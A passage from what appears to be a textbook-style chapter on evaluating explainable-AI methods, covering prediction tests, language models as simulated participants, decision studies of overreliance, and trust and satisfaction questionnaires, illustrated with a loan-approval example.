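| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Contradicts an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Rewritten freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

When the new question was close to the original, people often guessed correctly that GPT-4 would give the same answer, so the explanation could add little. When the new question contradicted an assumption, accuracy fell below the 50 per cent expected from guessing at random, so something was misleading people. They may have predicted that GPT-4 would repeat its original answer when the new condition had reversed it.

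The volunteers' written reasons show that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question. But volunteers sometimes abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail in the explanation that had no bearing on the new answer.

Hong and Roth suggest that the kinds of question that produce larger gains are better for testing explanations. Following this suggestion is risky because a developer could pick questions that make a method look good. It is safer to choose questions by working out beforehand which beliefs they can distinguish, as in the loan example.

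### How far prediction amounts to understanding

Hase and Bansal treat the ability to predict a model's outputs as a sign that a person understands why the model produces them. The loan officer who counts "yes" answers is a counterexample, predicting 14 of 16 outputs correctly without knowing that the features have different weights.

One way to make the claim more precise is to define understanding by what a person can do. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts such a definition from Timo Speith and colleagues. On their account, people understand something if they have one or more abilities related to understanding it. The account sorts these abilities into six clusters, roughly from the least to the most demanding:

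- Recognising: the officer knows that "0.4" is a share of the score.
- Assessing: the officer notices when a decision looks wrong.
- Predicting: the officer can say what the model will decide about a new applicant.
- Intervening: the officer can find a change that would turn a rejection into an approval.
- Explaining: the officer can tell an applicant how the features led to the decision.
- Designing: the officer could specify a model that meets the lender's requirements.

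Forward simulation tests only the third of these abilities. People can have a later ability without the earlier ones. An officer might predict rejections reliably without being able to judge whether they are fair.

Counterfactual simulation, as Hase and Bansal run it, also tests prediction, because the evaluator chooses the change. They report that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed asking users to edit the input until the output changed. That version tests whether users can intervene, because they have to work backwards from the decision they want. If an applicant has only an income, worth 4 points, an officer who knows the weights can see that either a clean record or savings would be enough for approval, but an officer who learned B would think that no single change could help.

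Abilities are arguably only signs of understanding, since an officer could understand the model well and explain it badly for lack of the right words. But an evaluator can only score what people do. Which ability to test depends on what the user needs. A rejected applicant who wants to reapply needs to intervene, while an auditor needs to assess the model and predict how it will treat future cases. A high prediction score is good evidence for the auditor's purpose but only indirect evidence for the applicant's. It also does not show that officers will make better lending decisions with the model's help.

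### Language models as simulated participants

Testing many explanation methods with people is expensive, so some researchers give the prediction task to a language model. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used this approach to compare explanations of text classifiers. The explanations described each classifier in terms of concepts, which are groups of related features. The procedure copies forward simulation:

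1. A prompt describes the task and may list the concepts that matter most to the classifier overall.
2. The prompt gives examples with the classifier's outputs and, in some versions, an explanation of each.
3. The language model predicts the classifier's outputs on new texts, without explanations.

The score is the share of correct predictions. The researchers compare it with the score from prompts without explanations. They ran 24,560 combinations of data, classifiers, methods and prompts with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, for about $7. Testing each combination with one human participant, at £3 a session, would have cost nearly £74,000.

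Poché and colleagues treat such tests as an approximation that can show which human studies are worth paying for, not as a replacement for those studies. In support, they cite a 2024 study by De Bona and colleagues, which found that results from simulated users tended to correlate with results from real ones.

Hong and Roth got less encouraging results when they gave their prediction task to two language models as well as to the volunteers. On the questions the volunteers had answered, the language-model yes/no predictions matched theirs 60.1 per cent of the time without explanations and 59.1 per cent with them. Random guessing, with "yes" and "no" equally likely, would produce 50 per cent agreement.

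The language models also gained far more from the explanations than the volunteers did. The weaker model improved by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger one by about 15, while the volunteers improved by two. The comparison is rough because the language models also saw explanations from other models and answered a larger set of questions. They also seem to have been allowed to decline to guess, while the volunteers had to answer, so some of the language models' gain may come from guessing more often once they had an explanation.

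These findings don't necessarily contradict the 2024 study. A simulated participant can disagree with people on many individual questions and still, on average, rank explanation methods in the same order as they do. Simulated participants may therefore be acceptable for ranking methods, but the gap that Hong and Roth found is too large to rely on them for measuring how much an explanation helps.

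The choice of language model also matters. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes earlier research in which the same written instructions produced significantly different responses from different models. Only one model's responses matched the simple expectation that the wording of a problem influences economists less than lay people. A more capable model is not necessarily a better substitute for a person. In Hong and Roth's study, the stronger model predicted well without explanations, which left less room for explanations to improve its predictions.

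*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) sets out conditions for using language models as virtual subjects. One condition is that the models' responses should show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as comparable human data. Evaluators running a prediction test therefore need some human results on the same task before they can trust the simulated ones.

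A score from a simulated participant is a computational metric, even though the procedure imitates an objective measure. A program calculates the score from the explained model, the explanation and a language model that stands in for the user, and no real user is observed. The score would change if someone replaced the language model or reworded the prompt. Reports should therefore name the language model and its version, give the prompt, and avoid phrases such as "users predicted".

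Simulated participants are useful for piloting. *UnexpectedParrots* uses language models' written reasoning to check whether they interpret a question as its designers intended. An evaluator could do the same with a prediction test to find ambiguous instructions or leaks before paying human participants. Simulated participants are much less suitable for testing whether an explanation is too long, because a language model can use a list of eighty feature weights that few people would finish reading.

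## Testing whether explanations improve decisions

Loan officers who can perfectly predict a model's recommendations may still lend badly if they don't know when to overrule it. A decision study tests whether explanations help them judge this. Officers make lending decisions with the model's advice available, and researchers score those decisions against the right answer, such as whether the applicant repaid, rather than against the model's output.

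### How to run a decision study

1. The evaluator collects past applications with known outcomes, including some on which the model is wrong.
2. A random draw puts each officer in one of three groups. The first gets no AI help, the second sees the model's advice, and the third sees the same advice with an explanation.
3. All the officers decide the same cases, without learning during the test whether they were right.
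4. The evaluator compares the groups on accuracy, time, how often they accepted wrong advice (overreliance) and how often they rejected correct advice.

The difference between the first two groups is the effect of the advice, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the explanation. The evaluator should also report the model's own accuracy on the same cases. If the model is more accurate than all three groups, the lender would get more accurate decisions by using the model alone, without the officers.

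A fourth group, shown faulty explanations, can help test whether the content of an explanation matters. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a control for doctors choosing insulin doses. The researchers made the faulty explanations by shuffling the contributions among the features, and didn't tell the doctors. The lender could use explanation B in the same way. If officers decide as well with B as with A, any benefit comes from seeing an explanation rather than from its content.

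Evaluators can measure overreliance only when the AI's advice is wrong, so a test needs enough errors, but not so many that people learn to ignore the AI. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), participants who did the easier versions of the task answered 30 test questions, and the AI gave wrong advice on six. With six errors, each one changes a person's overreliance score by about 17 percentage points, so a reliable average requires many participants.

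An explanation that helps officers decide faster saves money even when their accuracy stays the same. But if they also accept more wrong advice, they have probably stopped checking it.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Suppose officers decide 100 yes/no cases and the AI is right on 75 of them. With explanation X, they accept 90 per cent of the correct advice and 60 per cent of the wrong advice. With explanation Y, the figures are 80 and 30 per cent.

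| Out of 100 cases | Explanation X | Explanation Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 67.5 of 75 | 60 of 75 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 15 of 25 | 7.5 of 25 |
| Agreement with the AI | 82.5 | 67.5 |
| Correct decisions | 77.5 | 77.5 |

In a yes/no task, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer. Officers therefore make 77.5 correct decisions with either X (67.5 + 10) or Y (60 + 17.5).

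Some evaluators treat agreement with the AI as a behavioural sign of trust. By that measure, X scores 15 points higher than Y, although officers using X accept twice as many of the AI's errors. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) distinguish trust as an attitude from reliance as behaviour. They also point out that people can err by ignoring correct advice, which they call disuse. Officers do this more often with Y, rejecting 15 correct recommendations compared with 7.5 with X.

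The equal accuracy is a coincidence. If p is the share of cases on which the AI is right, then

accuracy = p × (share of correct advice accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong advice rejected)

If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the same acceptance rates give 85 per cent accuracy with X and 79 per cent with Y. If it is right 60 per cent of the time, they give 70 per cent with X and 76 per cent with Y. A study that includes more AI errors than officers will encounter at work can therefore lead evaluators to choose the wrong explanation. Evaluators should report both acceptance rates so that readers can recalculate accuracy for the error rate they expect. The recalculated accuracy is approximate, because people may also change how readily they accept advice when errors become more or less common.

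### Separating reliance from users' own judgement

Officers who agree with the AI may have reached the same answer on their own. Researchers can check this by asking for a decision before and after showing the advice. Suppose the officers, like the AI, are right on 75 of the 100 cases before they see any advice. They and the AI are both right on 55 cases and both wrong on 5. They disagree on the other 40, of which the officers get 20 right and the AI gets the other 20 right.

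*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four possible outcomes when the first decision and the advice differ. The last two columns apply them to the example, assuming that officers never change their minds when the AI agrees with them.

| First decision | Advice | What the officer does | Name | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance | 12.5 | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps to it | Incorrect self-reliance | 7.5 | 15 |
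| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance | 10 | 2.5 |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps to it | Correct self-reliance | 10 | 17.5 |

With either explanation, officers are right in 22.5 of the 40 disagreements, compared with 20 if they tossed a coin. If they always knew whom to believe, they would get all 40 right and reach 95 per cent accuracy overall. Neither explanation helps them much in telling good advice from bad, although X makes them defer more often and Y less often.

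*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines the reliance level as the probability of following the AI when its recommendation differs from the human's. This level is 0.56 (22.5/40) for X and 0.19 (7.5/40) for Y. It is a better measure of reliance than plain agreement, but it doesn't show whether people relied on the AI in the right cases.

The definition of overreliance also affects the figures. By the usual definition, officers with X accept 15 of 25 wrong recommendations. The four-way scheme excludes the five cases where they had already made the same mistake, so they overrely in 10 of 20. In the 55 cases that the officer and the AI both got right, the decisions don't show whether the officer used the advice.

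When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used it in a study of apartment prices:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The measure is undefined if the first guess equals the prediction.

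The first guess must also be independent of the explanation. In a pilot, people who had seen a simple model's weights on earlier apartments made first guesses closer to the model's prediction for the next apartment, before seeing that prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoided this by collecting all the first guesses before introducing the model.

### A preference that reversed

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared a prediction test with a decision study. Both used 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The researchers simulated an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time.

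They wrote two kinds of explanation. The inductive kind showed four other plates that the AI considered similar, and people had to work out what the plates had in common. The deductive kind listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Either kind could expose a mistake. For instance, one set of example plates revealed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

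In the prediction study, participants saw the true fat content of each plate and used the explanation to predict the AI's answer. Each person saw 12 plates with each kind of explanation. The researchers analysed data from 183 of the 200 people they recruited. In the decision study, other participants judged the fat content themselves. The researchers analysed data from 102 people, of whom 18 had no help from the AI, 19 saw only the AI's recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with both kinds of explanation, one after the other.

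| | Inductive (examples) | Deductive (ingredients) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction study: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Prediction study: people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Decision study: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision study: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Decision study: people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

The preference reversed between the two studies. In the decision study, people also trusted the AI more with deductive explanations (3.68 out of 5, against 3.44), although deductive explanations led them to accept about 52 per cent of its wrong recommendations, compared with 37 per cent for inductive ones.

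Prediction accuracy was the same for both kinds, so it did not reveal this difference. It was also low, given that participants would have matched the AI about 75 per cent of the time by ignoring the explanations and giving the true answer.

Overall accuracy would also have hidden the difference in the decision study, since combining the figures in the table gives about 74 per cent for inductive explanations and 73 per cent for deductive ones. Agreement with the AI works out at about 68 per cent for inductive explanations and 74 per cent for deductive ones. As with X and Y, agreement was higher for the explanation that let more errors through.

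Buçinca and colleagues think the preference reversed because of mental effort. People in the prediction study had to study the explanations, and they found the deductive kind more demanding. People making their own decisions could skip the hard thinking and accept the recommendation.

A third study is consistent with this account. Eleven people thought aloud while doing the decision task, and eight of them preferred inductive explanations, as most people had in the prediction study. The researchers suspect that talking made them pay more attention to the explanations. If so, thinking aloud, a standard way to test an interface, can change the behaviour that evaluators want to observe.

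The reversal may have other causes. The two main studies had different participants, only one group saw the true fat content, and the wording of the explanations differed slightly. But the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

The decision study is weaker evidence that explanations raise accuracy. People without AI were right 46 per cent of the time, those with recommendations alone 68 per cent, and those with explanations 74 per cent. But only 19 people saw recommendations alone, and the statistical test appears to treat each person's 24 answers as independent. People with explanations were also no more accurate than the AI itself, which was right 75 per cent of the time.

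### Seeing how a model works

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple linear model. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. In most of the experiments, the model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments, with the same predictions for nearly all of them, so differences in behaviour must come from how the researchers presented the model.

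In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at predicting its outputs. But on ordinary apartments, they followed their model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights followed theirs. Following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate than they were.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected it less than people who couldn't, so being able to predict the model didn't make them better at noticing when it was wrong. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices closer to the US average.

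In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the harm from showing the weights disappeared. The fourth tested whether the harm arises because a table of weights distracts people from the apartment. People were again worse at correcting the model when they saw the weights, but not when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

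Studies that ask for a decision both before and after the advice measure reliance more precisely, but making people decide first can remove a fault that would appear at work, where users often see the advice straight away. If the lender's officers will see the advice before deciding, at least one group in the study should too.

The results on error correction come from only three unusual apartments, two of them invented, so they show that transparency can make errors harder to spot but not how often it does.

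### When the AI is no better than the user

Several studies have reported that explanations improve decisions, but in many of them the AI would have done better alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight examples. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with AI help, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. When the AI is that much better than its users, anything that persuades them to accept more of its advice will raise their accuracy, even if it persuades them equally well when the advice is wrong.

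Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to classify beer reviews, classify book reviews or answer law school admission questions. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, which is a harder baseline to beat than a recommendation alone.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw the words behind its recommendation reached 88 per cent. No explanation significantly improved on showing only the recommendation and confidence in any of the three tasks. The beer study had about 100 people per group and their results varied little, so it would probably have detected a gain of 2 or 3 points. A large benefit is therefore unlikely.

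For the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's recommendation improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. For the book reviews, it improved decisions by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on the book reviews were easy to spot, and that people learned from them to be more careful.

The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Doubting the AI only helps people who can find the right answer themselves, and a wrong answer is harder to correct on a law question with four options than on a yes/no question.

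Buçinca and colleagues didn't show participants the AI's confidence, which may be why explanations seemed to help in their study. Lenders whose models produce reliable confidence scores should test whether showing an explanation with the score improves decisions more than showing the score alone.

### Explanations that expose mistakes

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the risk of being wrong, so an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task unaided. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. Having four exits made guesswork less likely to be mistaken for overreliance, because a random guess matches the AI's wrong answer a quarter of the time, compared with half the time in a yes/no task.

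A simulated AI recommended an exit from a maze and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

Highlighting the route made no detectable difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, it reduced overreliance, and in an exploratory analysis, it also raised accuracy. Describing the same route in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation, because readers had to trace every step themselves.

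In a small follow-up, the highlighting turned blue after the route crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong recommendation. In another study, people over-relied on the AI less when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Low-paid online participants may therefore rely on an AI more than professionals who are accountable for their decisions.

These experiments are good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, but their explanations were unusual because they could prove an answer wrong, for example by showing a route that went through a wall. A loan officer given a feature attribution can see that income counted for 0.4 of the score and still not know whether the applicant will repay. An explanation that quoted the payslip the income figure came from would be more like the maze explanations, because the officer could check the figure.

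Fluent text may instead increase overreliance on AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which this happened when written explanations supported the AI's answer, because people believed plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic.

Better decisions also don't show that an explanation is faithful, because an explanation can help people decide well without describing how any model works. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed their maze explanations by hand, and some of the explanations in Bansal and colleagues' study were arguments a person had chosen for each answer.

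### Experts and other tasks

Studies with professionals have had mixed results. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) describes two randomised experiments, one with factory workers looking for defective products and one with radiologists looking for lung lesions. Both compared an AI score alone with the same score plus a heatmap, and the researchers concluded that the heatmaps improved performance.

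*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a smaller gain. The average balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9 per cent with AI advice alone to 82.7 per cent with explanations as well. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to patients with and without melanoma. The average doesn't show that only 34 dermatologists improved, while 22 stayed the same and 20 did worse. Some of those 20 may have done worse by chance.

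The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time working alone, 87.7 per cent with AI advice and 88.5 per cent with both the advice and a saliency map. The last increase wasn't statistically significant. Comparing only the first and last figures would attribute the whole six-point gain to the explanation, although almost all of it appeared with the advice alone. Practice may also have contributed, because the neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in that order. The reviewers rated only eight of the studies they assessed (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias.

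*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In one of these, clinicians who saw explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Three of the 11 also reported problems such as overreliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

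The choice of task probably explains some of these differences. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the best form of support depends on the task. Its first study reveals the prediction and the explanation in separate stages, so researchers can see what each adds to the same decision. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), Lai, Chen and colleagues surveyed more than 80 papers, with tasks ranging from cancer diagnosis to counting jelly beans. They warn that results from artificial tasks may not apply to real ones.

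A lender can't assume that an explanation that helped dermatologists or maze-solvers will help its loan officers. Even a study of its own officers can't show whether the explanation helps them recognise good applicants whom the lender used to refuse, if the study uses only past loans with known outcomes.

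## Asking users about trust, satisfaction and understanding

An explanation can improve lending decisions and still annoy loan officers so much that they stop opening it. A short decision study probably won't reveal this problem, but a questionnaire might. Questionnaires are also inexpensive, so evaluators often use them to support claims about what users understand, even though ratings alone can't support such claims.

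### How a questionnaire becomes a score

In psychology, a construct is the quality that a questionnaire is meant to measure, such as satisfaction. Nobody can observe satisfaction directly, so an evaluator defines it, writes several statements about it, called items, and asks people how far they agree with them. People usually answer on a Likert scale, a row of options numbered 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

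Good questionnaire items take work to develop. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) describes how a team refined a scale for rating how understandable a model's input features are. Before any large-scale testing, the team interviewed experts to find missing and redundant items, used two focus groups of lay people to improve the wording, and ran a pilot with 89 participants.

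The Explanation Satisfaction Scale comes from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), which defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. The scale has eight items, each rated from 1 to 5. Suppose a loan officer who has worked with explanation A gives these ratings:

| Item (shortened) | Rating |
|---|---|
| I understand how the model works | 4 |
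| The explanation is satisfying | 4 |
| It has sufficient detail | 4 |
| It seems complete | 3 |
| It tells me how to use the model | 2 |
| It is useful to my goals | 4 |
| It shows me how accurate the model is | 1 |
| It lets me judge when to trust and not trust the model | 2 |

The ratings add up to 24, so the officer's score is 24/8, or 3.0. The evaluator then averages the scores of everyone in the group. Before adding up the ratings, the evaluator must reverse those for negative items, such as "I am wary of the system" on a trust scale. On a five-point scale, this means subtracting the rating from 6.

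The officer's three lowest ratings are on items about things that a list of shares was never meant to provide. Baer and colleagues left out two of these items, on using the model and on its accuracy, for this reason. The later version they worked from already lacked the third, on when to trust the model. On their five items, the same officer would score 3.8. Satisfaction scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same items.

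Averaging also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 3 to 4. It can hide disagreement too, because an average of 3 may mean that everyone is indifferent or that half the officers love the explanation and half hate it. Reports should show how many people chose each answer.

People should fill in the satisfaction scale after they have worked with the system. Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking about trust after individual trials, partway through and at the end. One strange error can destroy an officer's trust, and a single rating at the end wouldn't show when that happened.

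### Has anyone validated the satisfaction scale?

Researchers disagree about how much evidence is needed to call Hoffman and colleagues' scale valid. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that it is valid, while Baer and colleagues, writing in 2026, describe it as widely used but not psychometrically validated.

Hoffman and colleagues began with nine items for measuring satisfaction. At a meeting of explainable-AI researchers sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, 35 people judged whether each item was essential, useful or unnecessary. Hoffman's team converted the answers into a ratio from −1 to 1, where 0 means that half the judges found an item essential or useful. The average was 0.60 among computer scientists and 0.43 among people with doctorates, or about 80 and 72 per cent approval. The second average is below the 0.50 that Hoffman's team cites as the minimum, but they still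 read the results as reasonably high agreement. They dropped an item about irrelevant details because many judges found it confusing.

Next, eight students and junior researchers at Hoffman's own institute used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p < 0.08). The average of 42.75 is puzzling, because eight items rated from 1 to 5 can't add up to more than 40. The volunteers may have used the nine-item draft, which has a maximum of 45.

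Even a clear result would not have shown that readers noticed the errors in the bad explanations. These explanations were also sparse and contained irrelevant details, so readers could have given them low ratings just for being sparse.

Baer and colleagues' description is more accurate. The 2018 evidence shows that specialists thought the items belonged on the scale, but not that users' answers reflect a single construct or that higher scores correlate with anything else an evaluator cares about. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), the journal version of the work, cuts the scale to seven items and gives no validation figures where it presents them. It also warns that people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is "piecemeal or flawed". Evaluators still use the longer version, for example in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026).

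Other questionnaires have had more statistical testing, mainly by factor analysis, which groups items that people answer in similar ways. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found three groups of items, which its researchers interpret as transparency, usability and simulatability (roughly, whether people can work out what the system will do). A combined scale correlated with trust and performance. The researchers identified the groups only after collecting the data, so the scale needs confirming with new respondents. *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test* (2023) reports a questionnaire revised after a pilot study, along with a factor analysis and a comparison of the answers with quantitative metrics. Its researchers call the results promising.

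### Trust scales

To measure trust in AI, researchers most often use a questionnaire that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000 for automation in general. Seven of its twelve items express trust, such as "I can trust the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Jian, Bisantz and Drury treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so many researchers reverse the scores on the distrust items and average all twelve.

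In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rate them. A single scale from distrust to trust fitted the answers poorly, and the fit became acceptable only when the researchers treated trust and distrust as separate constructs.

Combining trust and distrust into one score can hide differences that separate scores preserve. Suppose one loan officer averages 6 out of 7 on both the trust and the distrust items, because she finds the model useful but thinks it needs watching. Another has no strong views and averages 4 on trust and 3 on distrust. With the distrust items reversed, their combined scores are 4.3 and 4.4, although the first officer will probably check the model's advice much more carefully.

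Changing the wording can also change what a questionnaire measures. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the validated questionnaires they use, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Researchers rarely retest the altered version.

Hoffman and colleagues assembled an eight-item trust scale, mostly from items in earlier scales. They infer that it is reliable from its similarity to tested scales, which is weaker evidence than testing it. Some items are also hard to interpret. One is the statement that the tool is very reliable and that the user "can count on it to be correct all the time". If a model is right 75 per cent of the time, a well-informed officer should disagree, which will lower the officer's trust score.

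### Why more trust isn't always better

Trust is an attitude. It differs from reliance and from the system's trustworthiness, and each can change without the others. An officer may distrust the loan model but follow it because a manager insists, or trust it but overrule it because of something the applicant said.

Visser and colleagues add that trust matters only when something is at risk. In the account they follow, a person with nothing to lose may feel confident but isn't really trusting. This is a problem for online studies that pay participants the same fee whatever the model does, because the participants' ratings may not carry over to officers who have to answer for bad loans.

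A good explanation should lower users' trust when it reveals that a model is using a bad reason, although many researchers assume that good explanations raise trust. Evaluators should look for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how trustworthy the system is. To test for it, they need ratings of at least two models that differ in quality.

Suppose officers use two explanation formats, each with two models, one that is right 90 per cent of the time and another that is right 60 per cent.

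| Format | Trust in the better model | Trust in the worse model |
|---|---|---|
| P | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Q | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Format Q is the better choice if the lender wants officers to notice when a model is poor. Officers who used Q trusted the worse model less, while those who used P trusted the two models almost equally. Researchers who looked only for the highest rating would choose P, because it gets more trust in both columns.

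### Consistent answers can still be wrong

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent scores, and researchers usually check this with Cronbach's alpha. If k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them, the standardised version is

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With five items and an average correlation of 0.70, this gives 3.5 ÷ 3.8, or 0.92, well above the 0.70 that many researchers accept. It shows that people who agreed strongly with one item tended to agree strongly with the others. It doesn't measure whether they understood the model, and officers who had all studied the incorrect explanation B could easily produce the same figure.

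In a study by Baer and colleagues, five satisfaction items correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.83, which implies a Cronbach's alpha between 0.90 and 0.96. The same ratings were only weakly related to how well people predicted the AI.

A high alpha doesn't show that the items measure one thing. Alpha rises with the number of items, so 20 items with an average correlation of only 0.30 reach about 0.90. Near-duplicate items also raise it, because someone who agrees that an explanation is satisfying will usually agree that they are satisfied with it.

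Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 for the satisfaction scale, but it seems to come from the people who judged whether the items were necessary, rather than from users rating an explanation. They also report an average correlation between items of 0.71, which would produce an alpha of about 0.95 with eight items, so one of the two figures is probably mislabelled.

Researchers can also check whether a questionnaire distinguishes the constructs it is meant to measure. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, ratings of satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, so the questionnaire couldn't separate them. The researchers attribute the overlap to a halo effect, in which a general impression affects every answer. The format may have strengthened this effect, because participants compared two kinds of explanation on each item, and somebody who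 liked one kind could favour it on every item. The researchers still reported the constructs separately, partly because earlier work treats them as distinct, but readers should count the two ratings as one piece of evidence.

*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) is a better model for reporting. It lists the items and gives reliability figures and loadings, which show how closely each item tracks its construct. All the loadings exceeded 0.60. The researchers say they could not calculate such statistics for usability, which had only one item. These checks are worth doing, but they compare ratings with other ratings, so finding out whether people understood an explanation requires a test.

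### Empty explanations

A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but gives no new information. In the Social Security experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, one such message was "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual", which only repeated the answer participants had just seen. In the informative version, the reason for filing late was that a long life makes higher monthly payments worth waiting for. Each of the three groups had 63 people.

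On the test, people who had read the informative messages missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who had read the empty messages and 2.87 for those who had read none. The informative group's error was statistically significantly smaller than the empty-message group's, but not the no-message group's (p = 0.07). The informative group also earned significantly higher bonuses for accuracy than either of the others.

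The two groups that received messages were about equally satisfied with the AI agent that sent them. The researchers tested for equality directly and found that any difference was probably smaller than half a point on a seven-point scale (p = 0.048). These ratings alone would have given an evaluator no reason to prefer the informative messages.

But the questionnaire items explain some of this result. Two of the three statements averaged into the score were about whether people had enjoyed the agent or the collaboration, and people can enjoy an agent that teaches them nothing. On three other statements, about whether the explanations had helped, the informative messages scored 0.30 standard deviations higher, but with 63 people per group the study was too small to tell whether the difference was real. So the experiment shows that enjoyment is a poor guide to quality, but not that people can't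 tell an informative explanation from an empty one.

The researchers had also expected people who saw empty messages to be more satisfied than people who saw no messages, but they found no significant difference. They compared ratings of the practice session, because the group with no messages had no explanations to rate.

Earlier studies, as summarised by Shymanski and colleagues, had mixed results. Malin Eiband and colleagues found that empty explanations raised trust in a system recommending healthy choices as much as real ones did. Bingjie Liu found that empty explanations raised trust when people thought a human, but not a machine, had written them. In an image task, Mahsan Nourani and colleagues found that people's confidence differed between meaningful and meaningless heatmaps. Empty explanations may be easier to spot in images, where people can see that the highlighted patch is unrelated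 to the object.

### Misleading explanations

A misleading explanation does more harm than an empty one because it gives people a false belief. Baer and colleagues cite three studies in which incorrect explanations raised trust, and two in which nonsensical or inaccurate ones could lower it. The effect on trust probably depends on whether people can recognise the error.

An explanation can mislead even if all its numbers are correct. The loan model gives one point for a long-held bank account, which young people and recent immigrants seldom have. An explanation that mentions only income, repayment record and savings covers nine of the ten points, so it would pass a rule that explanations must cover 80 per cent of the score. Officers who worry about discrimination would probably trust the model more after reading it. Yet the bank account decides the outcome for an applicant with a clean record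 and savings but no income. The model refuses this applicant at 5 points, but would approve them at 6 if they had a long-held account.

No questionnaire given to those officers could reveal the omission, because they would answer honestly about what they had read. To find it, the evaluator has to compare the explanation with the model.

### When felt understanding exceeds real understanding

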